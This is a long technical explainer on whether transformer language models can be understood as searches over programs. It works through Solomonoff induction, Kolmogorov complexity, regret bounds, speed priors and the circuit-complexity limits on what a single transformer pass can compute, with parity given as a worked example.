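# Can neural sequence models be modelled as searches over programs?

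## What is claimed when a language model is called a search over programs?

A language model is a computer system that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot writes its answers by choosing a piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

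A much older theory deals with the same task. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as the extrapolation of a very long sequence of symbols. In one of his models, a sequence has a high starting probability if short inputs would make a general-purpose computer produce it. He had already circulated the idea in a 1960 technical report. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, quote the report's opening, which gives "a passage of English text" as an example of such a sequence. The method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts by taking a weighted average over all programs, with more starting weight on the short ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. The success of large neural networks has nonetheless revived discussion of it, and Sterkenburg (2026), himself a sceptic, observes in *Solomonoff Induction* that researchers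 regularly bring it in as a possible part of the explanation of deep learning.

Whether a transformer resembles such a predictor depends a good deal on the kind of resemblance. People use the same description for at least four different claims, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### How a language model predicts

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed, numbered vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer applies attention, which updates each vector with information from the vectors at earlier positions, and then a small network, which transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities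 that sum to one. The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds in these calculations, and a large model has billions of them.

Predicting one token at a time is enough to give a probability to a whole text, because the separate probabilities multiply:

$$p(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

The usual score for such a predictor is the log loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

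Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. For a batch of text, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times with fresh text. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. The model's predictions can still improve over a long passage because it has more text to base them on, and researchers call that improvement in-context learning.

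The loss is measured in bits because it is also a file size. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, turns any predictor into a compressor. With exact arithmetic, the size of the compressed text is within a couple of bits of the predictor's total log loss. Training a model to predict well is therefore the same as training it to compress well. Program length is also measured in bits, which is much of why the comparison with Solomonoff is tempting. But the training loss contains no term for program length. It measures only how well the model predicts the text, so if training favours short programs, that preference must come from something other than the loss formula.

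### Programs, circuits and Kolmogorov complexity

Here, a program is a finite set of instructions that a computer can run to output either text or the probabilities of the next symbol. Some programs make random choices as they run, so they define a probability for each text instead of producing one fixed text.

Two idealised computers come up constantly in this subject, the Turing machine and the Boolean circuit. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it follows the rules to read one cell of the tape, write a symbol and move one cell along. It handles inputs of any length, and it may run for ever. A universal Turing machine reads the description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it, which makes it a theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. A Boolean circuit consists of gates, each of which computes a simple function such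 as AND, OR or NOT, connected by wires that run from the inputs to the output and never loop back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through them. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a rule for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits. A transformer producing a single token resembles a circuit in that its number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the question. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that circuits of threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a cut-off, can be regarded as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

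One string of 1,000 bits alternates, 010101 and so on, and another records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The fifteen-character Python program `print("01"*500)` prints the first. For the second, there is almost certainly no better program than one that contains the whole string and an instruction to print it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program at least eleven bits shorter than the string itself.

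The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine. It is tiny for the alternating string and close to 1,000 for nearly all records of coin tosses. Circuit size shows much the same contrast. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 999 in binary, a circuit can represent a string by taking a position as input and returning the bit at that position. The circuit for the alternating string only has to return the last digit of the position, while the circuit for the coin tosses amounts to a table of the string.

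Log loss also separates the two strings. A predictor that has learned the alternation and gives the right symbol a probability of 99% loses about 14.5 bits over the thousand symbols. The expected loss on the coin tosses is at least 1,000 bits for any predictor.

In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi describes Kolmogorov complexity as a by-product of Solomonoff's work on induction. Kolmogorov reached the idea independently, and it is named after him. Three of its properties matter for neural networks.

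- No algorithm computes it for every string, so experiments have to use a substitute, such as the size of a string after ordinary file compression.
- The definition puts no limit on running time, and the shortest program for a string might take longer than the age of the universe to print it. Goldberg and colleagues therefore work mostly with time-bounded versions, which count only programs that finish within a given number of steps. A bounded program, in the sense relevant to transformers, has a limit on its length, its running time and its memory.
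- The value depends on the choice of universal machine. Between any two machines the difference never exceeds some constant, however long the string, but the constant can be as large as one likes. A machine that has our particular record of coin tosses built in could print it at the command of a single bit.

Sterkenburg concludes from this dependence that, for any predictor a computer can run, someone could choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Saying that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction therefore conveys very little unless the speaker names the machine, or at least the measure of simplicity.

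In one sense, a language model is a program. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) sets out the essentially complete procedure in about 50 lines of pseudocode, and those lines together with the weights will run on a computer. The program is very long, since 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, the rate Delétang and colleagues use. Nobody disputes that a model is a program in this sense, but that doesn't explain why it predicts well. The claims worth arguing over concern much shorter programs whose behaviour the long one might reproduce.

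A program is also more specific than the function it computes. A program can add two numbers below 100 by carrying digits or by looking up the answer in a table of 10,000 entries, and an observer who sees only the sums cannot tell which method it uses. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, regardless of which program a given network runs. Evidence that a network computes a simple function therefore does not establish that it computes the function in a simple way.

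### Expressivity, learnability and inductive bias

The expressivity of a network is the set of functions that some setting of its weights can compute. Learnability concerns which of those functions a given training procedure finds from a feasible amount of data and computation. A network may be able to compute a function that no feasible training procedure would find. For example, if modern encryption is secure, there are functions that a short program with a secret key computes quickly but that no efficient learner can predict from examples. Theorists often define learnability precisely as probably approximately correct learning. The learner sees random examples from some source and must, with high probability, produce a rule that makes few mistakes on new examples from the same source.

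Data alone never settle which rule to adopt. The sequence 0101010101 perfectly fits both the hypothesis that the alternation continues and the hypothesis that every later symbol is zero. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such hypothesis to another. Sterkenburg stresses that every learning method that can actually run must have an inductive bias, which helps it on some data and harms it on others. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a function with a short program may need a deep circuit, or may score as complex when measured with a file compressor.

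### Four claims

People who connect language models with Solomonoff have not all been saying the same thing. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, collect several versions. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of universal Turing machines in the hope of building a universal predictor into the weights. Young and Witbrock proposed modelling transformers as bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei went further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and argued that ordinary training already approximates Solomonoff's starting weights. Zenil and colleagues reject that last idea, yet they allow that a language model may learn program-like procedures. Their position is consistent, because at least four claims are in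 play:

1. The representation claim: some setting of the weights makes the network compute what a given program computes.
2. The volume claim: the architecture gives simple programs more of the weight space, so that weights chosen at random tend to compute simple functions.
3. The training claim: gradient descent picks out simple programs over complicated ones that fit the training data equally well.
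4. The in-context claim: the trained model, with its weights fixed, itself weighs programs against one another as it reads.

Only the training claim and the in-context claim describe a search, and the two searches happen at different times. Gradient descent would search as it changes the weights, perhaps over months, whereas a model that weighs programs in context would search within a single passage.

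A mathematical proof can settle the representation claim for a given number of layers, numerical precision and length of text, either by constructing weights that implement the program or by showing that none exist. A successful training experiment also shows that such weights exist, at least for the inputs tested, but a failed one does not rule them out, because gradient descent may not have found them.

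The obvious way to test the volume claim, without any training, is to draw the weights at random many times, record which function the network computes each time, and check whether simple functions appear more often than complicated ones. They could, because the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes, sends many settings to the same function. For example, exchanging two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Solomonoff's theory contains a close parallel, in which a universal machine is fed coin tosses as its program and any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For the test to be fair, experimenters have to state how they draw the weights and how they measure simplicity, since either choice could produce the effect or hide it.

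Testing the claim about training requires networks trained on examples that several functions fit, where those functions disagree on other inputs. A trained network's outputs on those other inputs show which function it learned. Attributing that result to gradient descent also requires a comparison with randomly drawn networks that happen to fit the same examples, because the bias towards that function may come from the architecture. Outputs identify a function but not the program that computes it, so a claim about programs in the strict sense also requires examining how the network computes internally.

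The in-context claim can be tested by tracking how a model's predictions change within a passage. An experimenter can take a limited class of programs, calculate what a weighted average over them would predict after each symbol, and compare the model's probabilities with the result. The natural measure is regret, the extra loss in bits that one predictor has compared with another on the same sequence. Good prediction alone is weak evidence for the claim, because a model that only counts which symbol tends to follow the last few will also do well on the alternating string. A short program can predict 01 0011 000111 and so on, where the runs keep growing, but the counting model will do badly on it because it cannot predict when a run will end once the run is longer than the stretch of symbols it uses.

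The representation claim comes closest to being a precondition for the others, because training cannot find weights that do not exist, and a model cannot weigh programs in context if no setting of its weights lets it do so. But it does not guarantee any of them, as the encryption example shows. The volume claim could hold while the training claim fails, because gradient descent follows a slope from a particular starting point and might end in a small region of weight space that random draws would almost never hit. The reverse is also possible, because a penalty on large weights during training might push networks towards simple functions that random draws seldom produce.

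The in-context claim is the most independent of the three. A network that has learned only to predict alternation computes a very simple function without weighing any programs. A network that does weigh thousands of programs as it processes a sequence may need intricate parameters to do so, and it may have learned to favor short programs from training data in which they had produced most of the sequences.

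## How does prediction by searching over programs work, and do random programs add anything?

Solomonoff induction is a weighted average over programs, and the arithmetic is the same whether the pool contains two programs or every program. Each program assigns a probability to every possible text and starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The procedure resembles a search because the weight moves, symbol by symbol, towards the programs that have predicted the text well so far, although it never selects a single program.

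### The average, the update and the prediction

If pᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to a text x, and wᵢ is the program's starting weight, the average (usually called the mixture) gives x the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x)$$

The prediction for the next symbol a is the fraction of that probability that belongs to texts in which a follows x:

$$\xi(a \mid x) = \frac{\xi(xa)}{\xi(x)}$$

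As Sterkenburg sets out, the same predictions come from a procedure that works through the text one symbol at a time:

1. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
2. For each possible next symbol, average the programs' probabilities using the current weights. This average is the prediction.
3. When the next symbol arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability that the program had given to it, and return to the first step.

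The multiplication is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If one program gave the symbol a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the first program's weight grows ninefold relative to the second's. A program that gave the symbol a probability of zero loses all its weight permanently.

The starting weights are the universal prior. A program n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves it. Each weight is the chance of producing that program by coin tosses. If no program is the opening part of a longer one, no run of tosses can produce two different programs, so the weights total at most 1, even for infinitely many programs.

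### A pool of two programs

Suppose the pool contains only two programs. One alternates 0 and 1 and has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The other tosses a fair coin for every symbol and has a starting weight of 2⁻³, which is 128 times the weight of the alternating program. The lengths are illustrative, since real ones depend on the choice of universal machine.

Suppose the text is 010101... The alternating program gives every symbol a probability of 1, so step 3 doesn't change its weight. The coin program gives every symbol a probability of one half, so its weight halves each time. After seven symbols the coin program has lost its initial advantage, and after ten more the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the alternating program.

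| Alternating bits so far | Odds, alternation to coin | Mixture's probability for the expected next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 128 | 0.504 |
| 7 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8 to 1 | 0.944 |
| 17 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 |

The last figure is (1,024 × 1 + 1 × ½) ÷ 1,025. The change is quick but not abrupt, and at seven bits the prediction is exactly halfway between the two programs' predictions.

If the eighteenth symbol then breaks the pattern, the mixture loses 11 bits on it, because the mixture had given that symbol a probability of only 1 in 2,050. The alternating program's weight falls to zero, and every later prediction is one half. Over all eighteen symbols, the mixture still does almost as well as the coin program, losing 18.01 bits against 18, because it lost only about 7 bits on the first seventeen, where the coin program lost 17.

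### The regret bound

That near-tie is an instance of a general bound, and the proof takes two lines. For any program i in the pool and any text x,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x) \;\ge\; w_i\, p_i(x)$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 p_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w_i$$

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the second line. Its left side is the mixture's total log loss on the text, and its right side is program i's loss plus the constant −log₂ wᵢ. The mixture's regret against program i is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ. If the program is n bits long and has weight 2⁻ⁿ, this bound is n bits.

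In the example, the mixture's total loss never exceeds the alternating program's by more than 10 bits, even on a text of a billion symbols. The bound holds for each individual text, whether or not a program in the pool generated it. But it only compares the mixture with the programs in the pool, so if they all predict a text badly, the mixture may too.

Many programs compute the same function, and the bound can use the shortest of them. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the bound for the pool of all programs using the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest program.

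The bound is more useful for longer texts. Regret of at most 1,000 bits against a 1,000-bit program averages to at most 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols. Over 100 binary symbols, the same bound is useless, because a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol loses only 100 bits in total.

If some n-bit program predicts a text with certainty, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less. Its total loss cannot exceed n bits, so this can happen at most n times. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that simulates fluid flow and produces an endless stream of data. The length of the simulation's code limits the number of errors, however complicated the stream looks.

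Solomonoff also proved a limit on the mixture's errors when the source of the text is random. The squared differences between the mixture's probability for each symbol and the true probability, summed over an endless text, come on average to at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, apart from a constant. If that program is 100 bits long, the limit is about 69, so on average the mixture's probability is wrong by more than 0.1 for at most about 6,900 symbols. Hutter (2005) points out in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* that this kind of bound doesn't show when those errors occur.

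Solomonoff's predictor does not converge to the right probabilities on every sequence. Hutter and Muchnik found exceptions among sequences that count as random for a fair coin by the strictest usual definition, and *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends their result to a wider family of sources. These exceptions have a combined probability of zero, so they do not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, and the regret bound still holds for them, as it does for every other text.

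### Random programs from a deterministic machine

The coin program in the example is a random program, but Solomonoff's own best-known definition contains no such programs. It uses a deterministic universal machine U, which reads an input and prints a text, and it gives x the probability that the output begins with x when the input consists of fair coin tosses:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

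Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and the sum counts each input only up to the point where U has printed x. Every p prints one fixed text. As Grau-Moya and colleagues note, such a program gives the observed symbols a probability of either 1 or 0, so learning means ruling out the programs whose output disagrees with the text. A single unexpected symbol rules out a program permanently, so this looks like a poor way to predict anything that involves chance.

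Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that coin tosses on a universal machine and mixtures over all random programs define exactly the same set of predictors. Earlier proofs had shown only that the two kinds of predictor agree up to a constant factor.

One half of the proof consists of regrouping the sum. The input to a universal machine has two parts. The first is a code that selects one machine Tᵢ from a complete list, and U then imitates Tᵢ with the rest of the input. If the code is cᵢ bits long, coin tosses produce it with probability 2 to the power of −cᵢ. The remaining tosses then serve as the input of Tᵢ, and a deterministic machine that reads coin tosses is a random program. So

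$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-c_i}\, \lambda_i(x)$$

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ prints x first when its input is random. This is a mixture over random programs, in which the starting weight of each is the chance of tossing its code.

The other half starts from a mixture and builds a machine for it. If a program has weight 0.375, which is ¼ + ⅛, the new machine reserves one 2-bit code and one 3-bit code for it, so coin tosses select it with probability 0.375. The same method works for every weight that a computer can approximate from below. Sterkenburg later noticed that this half of the argument did not guarantee that the new machine was universal, and he repaired it by adding a universal machine to the list at a suitable place.

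In the theorem, "all random programs" includes programs that may get stuck and print nothing more, so their probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The theorem matches the two classes as wholes, meaning that each universal machine gives the same predictor as some set of weights, and each permitted set of weights gives the same predictor as some universal machine.

The coin also doesn't have to be fair. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that almost any computable source of random bits yields the same class of predictors, as long as no single infinite sequence has a positive probability and the source can produce the code of every machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues used a result of this kind to draw program symbols with unequal probabilities, which gave them 137 times as many interesting programs from the same number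 of draws without giving up universality in the limit. Sterkenburg used his result to question whether the predictors themselves favour short inputs. Only the fair coin always makes shorter inputs more probable than longer ones, so if other sources define the same predictors, the preference for short inputs may belong more to one way of writing the definition than to the predictors.

### A 90/10 coin

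A biased coin illustrates how deterministic programs handle randomness. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a run of 1,000 tosses contains 900 heads and 100 tails. A random program with this bias built in gives the run a probability of 0.9⁹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, so its log loss is about 469 bits. A deterministic program has to print these exact tosses in order.

A program can output a particular run of coin tosses by decoding a seed, a string of bits stored with the program. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the decoder, which runs arithmetic coding in reverse. The decoder treats the seed as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it assigns the first 90% of that range to heads and the rest to tails, then divides each part in the same proportions for the second toss, and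 so on. Each run of tosses therefore gets an interval whose width equals the run's probability.

For the run heads, heads, tails, the interval goes from 0.729 to 0.81. The seed 11000 is the binary fraction for 0.75, and whatever bits follow it, the number stays below 0.78125, so these five bits determine the three tosses. A plain record would take only three bits, but the shortest seed is never more than 2 bits longer than the log loss. For the thousand tosses it has about 469 bits, against 1,000 for a plain record. The only other things needed are the decoder and the number 0.9, which together make up a short program.

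The two accounts agree exactly when we count every seed that produces a given run. The decoder prints the run for every seed inside the run's interval, and the total probability of these seeds is the width of the interval, 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. The random program gives the run the same probability. The general result is older than the theorem of Wood and colleagues. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), the English translation of Leonid Levin's 1971 thesis, proves that a suitable process can turn fair coin tosses into samples from any computable probability distribution.

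Like the biased coin, text is only partly governed by rules. Grammar sometimes almost determines the next word, but no short program could predict which name a novelist picks for a character. A deterministic program that prints the novel has to contain that name, in effect in its seed, while a random program contains the rules and a probability for each name. By the equivalence theorem, both descriptions lead to the same class of ideal predictors, so random programs add nothing to what Solomonoff induction can predict. They are still the more convenient standard for a language model, because it outputs probabilities rather than one fixed continuation.

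The example also shows that the Kolmogorov complexity of a large body of text can be a poor guide to the complexity of the rules behind it, which are the part that a predictor can learn. For a million tosses of the 90/10 coin, the decoder hardly grows, while the seed grows to about 469,000 bits, so nearly all of the shortest program records chance events.

### Why the single shortest program is not enough

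Finding the best program and discarding the rest takes less computation. Minimum description length (MDL) chooses the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. In its two-part form, the description consists of a program that gives probabilities and a code for the data based on those probabilities, so the total length is the program's length plus its log loss. In the one-part form, the description is a single deterministic program, including its seed, that prints the data.

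In the pool of two programs, after eight alternating bits, the coin program's description is 3 + 8 = 11 bits long and the alternating program's is 10. Two-part MDL chooses only the alternating program, so it gives the expected next bit a probability of 1. The mixture keeps both programs and gives it 0.83. If the next bit breaks the pattern, the mixture's log loss is 2.6 bits, while the MDL predictor's is infinite because it gave that bit zero probability.

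Hutter studied the one-part form, in which the predictor replaces the sum in M(x) with its largest term. The two are very close on a logarithmic scale, where they never differ by much more than twice the logarithm of the shortest program's length (about 18 bits for a 500-bit program). But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and small discrepancies in each can make the ratio very inaccurate.

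The shortest-program predictor can never converge to the 90/10 coin's true probability of 0.9, however many tosses it learns from. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the odds it gives for heads against tails are always a power of two. The coin's true odds are 9 to 1, and the closest available odds on either side are 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889, and 16 to 1, a probability of 0.941. Hutter's general proof that the method fails on some random sources relies on the same kind of gap.

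The method does better on deterministic sequences, but ties between programs can cause trouble. Hutter constructed a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever and nearly all the other 64-bit programs print some number of zeros and then a one. At each step, the shortest program that continues with a zero and the shortest that switches to a one are equally long. The shortest-program predictor therefore can't use length to choose between them, and this can go on for 2⁶⁴ − 2 steps of an all-zero sequence. Averaging over the programs solves the problem, because at each step only one program switches to a one and a huge number continue with zeros. Over all those steps, the probabilities that the average assigns to the wrong symbol add up to only about 44.

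The machine is contrived, and Hutter does not suggest that the method fails on sequences that occur in practice. But the result matters for the equivalence, which holds between averages. A learner that keeps only the shortest deterministic program is a different predictor and sometimes performs much worse.

### Why no computer can run the ideal

No predictor that a computer can run can satisfy the regret bound for the pool of all programs. Sterkenburg gives a simple form of the argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction.

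No computable predictor has a constant bound on its regret against every program. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a text one symbol at a time by running the predictor on the text so far and adding whichever symbol, 0 or 1, has a predicted probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. But this procedure is itself a program, hardly longer than the predictor, and it predicts the text without any loss, so the predictor's regret against it grows by at least one bit per symbol forever.

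A computer can approximate Solomonoff's M(x) by running more and more inputs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x. The total rises towards M(x), but no algorithm can determine in general how much is still missing, because an input that has printed nothing so far may still print something later.

Predictions are even harder to compute than M, because each is a ratio of two totals that both rise as the computation runs, so the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a computer cannot even approximate all the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. If a computer could, we could start a text with ones, wait until the approximation shows a probability above one half for another one, add a zero instead, and repeat. The resulting text would be computable, so the predictions should converge to the correct symbols,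 but the predictor would give the wrong symbol a probability above one half infinitely often.

Sterkenburg objects that using the approximations for prediction requires someone to decide when to stop refining them. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

### What bounded versions cost

The most direct remedy is to limit the pool of programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a version of M that caps each program's length, number of steps, and output size. A computer can evaluate this version, and the two-line proof still applies to every program left in the pool. Putnam's construction still produces a text that defeats the predictor, but a program that follows his construction has to run the entire limited mixture for each symbol, so it needs more time than the pool allows.

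Searching over programs is difficult because there are so many of them. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bit strings of up to 100 bits. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need around 80,000 years to run them all for just one step each.

Levin search divides the time more carefully, for problems where finding one working program is enough. In the version Filan and colleagues describe, the search runs in phases, and phase k runs every program of n bits, for n up to k, for 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ steps. Each extra bit of length therefore halves a program's share of the time. An n-bit program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least n + log₂ t, so doubling its running time delays it by one phase, as does adding one bit to its length. The search needs no advance estimate of the length or the running time.

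A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, by which time the search has performed about 62 billion steps. At a billion steps per second, that takes about a minute. A 40-bit program with the same running time would take the search about three and a half years, because search time grows much faster with program length than with running time.

The speed prior is a mixture that trades program length against running time at the same rate. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and Filan and colleagues study a variant in which an n-bit program that takes t steps to print the text has weight 2⁻ⁿ ÷ t. The two-line proof gives a regret of at most n + log₂ t bits against a deterministic program. If the program takes a trillion steps to print a million symbols, its running time adds only about 40 bits to the bound. Filan and colleagues also cover random sources whose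 probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. For these sources, the comparable penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length.

So the loss in accuracy is small, but the computation remains enormous. The best method that Filan and colleagues give for their variant takes doubly exponential time, so even the number of digits in the step count grows exponentially with the length of the text. Schmidhuber's original is faster, taking exponential time in general and only polynomial time on a sequence that some program can print in polynomial time.

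That saving weakens the guarantee on random data. In Schmidhuber's version, the weight of an n-bit program is roughly 2⁻²ⁿ ÷ t, so every bit of the program counts twice, including those of its seed. For the thousand tosses of the 90/10 coin, the 469-bit seed counts as 938 bits. The resulting bound would allow 469 bits of regret, and it grows in proportion to the number of tosses. Filan and colleagues proved that this prior predicts deterministic sequences well, but left the random case open and suspect that their stronger guarantee does not extend to it. Deterministic and random programs may therefore stop being interchangeable once the weights depend on running time.

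Neither speed prior runs in polynomial time on every text. The proof again uses Putnam's construction. If one did, the text designed to defeat it could also be produced in polynomial time, but both priors provably learn such texts. A predictor with a weaker guarantee can avoid this limit. Filan and colleagues contrast their work with a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. Its user must fix in advance how long and how slow the programs may be, and the guarantee covers only sources within those limits.

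## Which programs can a transformer represent?

The programs a transformer can represent with suitable weights depend largely on how long it can compute before it answers. A single forward pass, which runs through the layers once to produce one token, allows only shallow computations. A transformer can carry out far longer computations if it first writes intermediate tokens or runs its layers repeatedly.

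Parity shows the difference. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A short program can compute it by keeping one bit in memory, starting at 0, and flipping it at every 1 in the string. On 1101 the bit takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1, so the parity is 1. Although the program is short, it takes one step per symbol. A string of 1,000 symbols therefore needs 1,000 steps in a row, more than a transformer with 50 layers can take in one pass.

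### Why one pass is a shallow computation

In a forward pass, a transformer processes the vectors at all positions in parallel, one layer at a time. A longer text adds vectors to each layer but does not add layers, so the total arithmetic grows while the longest chain of dependent calculations stays about the same length.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input's length. Each gate in a threshold circuit compares the number of 1s among its inputs with a cut-off.

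The theorem assumes that for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. It also assumes that the small networks inside the layers need only about log n bits of working memory. The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, one layer at a time:

1. A number with c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values. A circuit of depth 3 can therefore compute any function of it by listing every case. This takes care of the feed-forward networks and, with a larger list, of the comparison between two positions that determines how much attention one pays to the other.
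2. Attention also has to add up n numbers. Threshold circuits can do this, with suitable rounding, in a fixed depth d₊.
3. Each layer therefore adds the same depth, 9 + 2d₊, to the circuit. A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d₊)d, and n does not appear in that formula.

The circuits for different input lengths must also come from a single algorithm. If each length could have an unrelated circuit, some families would solve problems that no algorithm can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a single Turing machine with very little memory can print the circuit for any given length.

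The bound does not depend much on the type of attention. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, which gives every available position some weight. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. In the average-hard version, tied positions share the weight equally. Strobl (2023) proved the same bound for that version in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives an equivalent description, in which any such transformer becomes a formula of first-order logic that can use "for most positions" as well as "for all" and "for some".

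Several familiar problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a context-free grammar, supplied as part of the input, can generate a given sentence. Another is deciding whether a set of Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules, is consistent. Both are among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time, so if TC⁰ contained either, it would contain all of P. Most theorists doubt that it does, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists this as an open question.

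A transformer probably also can't represent a program that finds a route through a network of one-way streets, or one that simulates an arbitrary finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can represent some automata, such as the two-state automaton for parity. Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is a standard example of a hard case.

These limits concern exact answers on inputs of every length. They do not prevent a transformer from solving any of these problems up to a fixed length, since a large enough circuit of small depth can store the answer to every input that short. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point themselves, and it matters in practice because all real models have a maximum input length.

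### Parity in a single pass

Parity belongs to TC⁰ because counting can replace the step-by-step program. A circuit can use n threshold gates, where gate k outputs 1 if the string contains at least k ones, and add their outputs with alternating signs to get the parity. For 1101, the gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. All the gates work at once, so the circuit's depth stays the same for longer strings.

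Programs of this kind are easier to write in RASP, a small programming language designed to match the parts of a transformer (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021, *Thinking Like Transformers*). Its variables are sequences with one value per position. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a feed-forward network does. `select` builds a table that marks which positions each position should collect information from, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

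In RASP, three lines compute parity:

```
ones   = select(tokens, "1", ==)
count  = selector_width(ones)
parity = count % 2
```

On the input 1101, `select` marks positions 1, 2 and 4 in every row of the table. `selector_width` counts the marks in each row and returns 3, 3, 3, 3. The last line takes the remainder after division by 2 and returns 1, 1, 1, 1, so every position holds the answer.

Attention computes averages, so a transformer has to count indirectly. Suppose the input begins with a special start token, and an attention head gives equal weight to that token and to every 1. If there are k ones, each of these positions gets a weight of 1/(k + 1). If the head copies the value 1 from the start token and 0 from everywhere else, its output is also 1/(k + 1). For 1101, the output is ¼, and the feed-forward network then only has to convert ¼ into "odd".

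The trick depends on precision, because 1/(k + 1) and 1/(k + 2) get closer together as k grows. A number of bits proportional to log n is enough to separate them. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so some neighbouring values round to the same number before k reaches 200.

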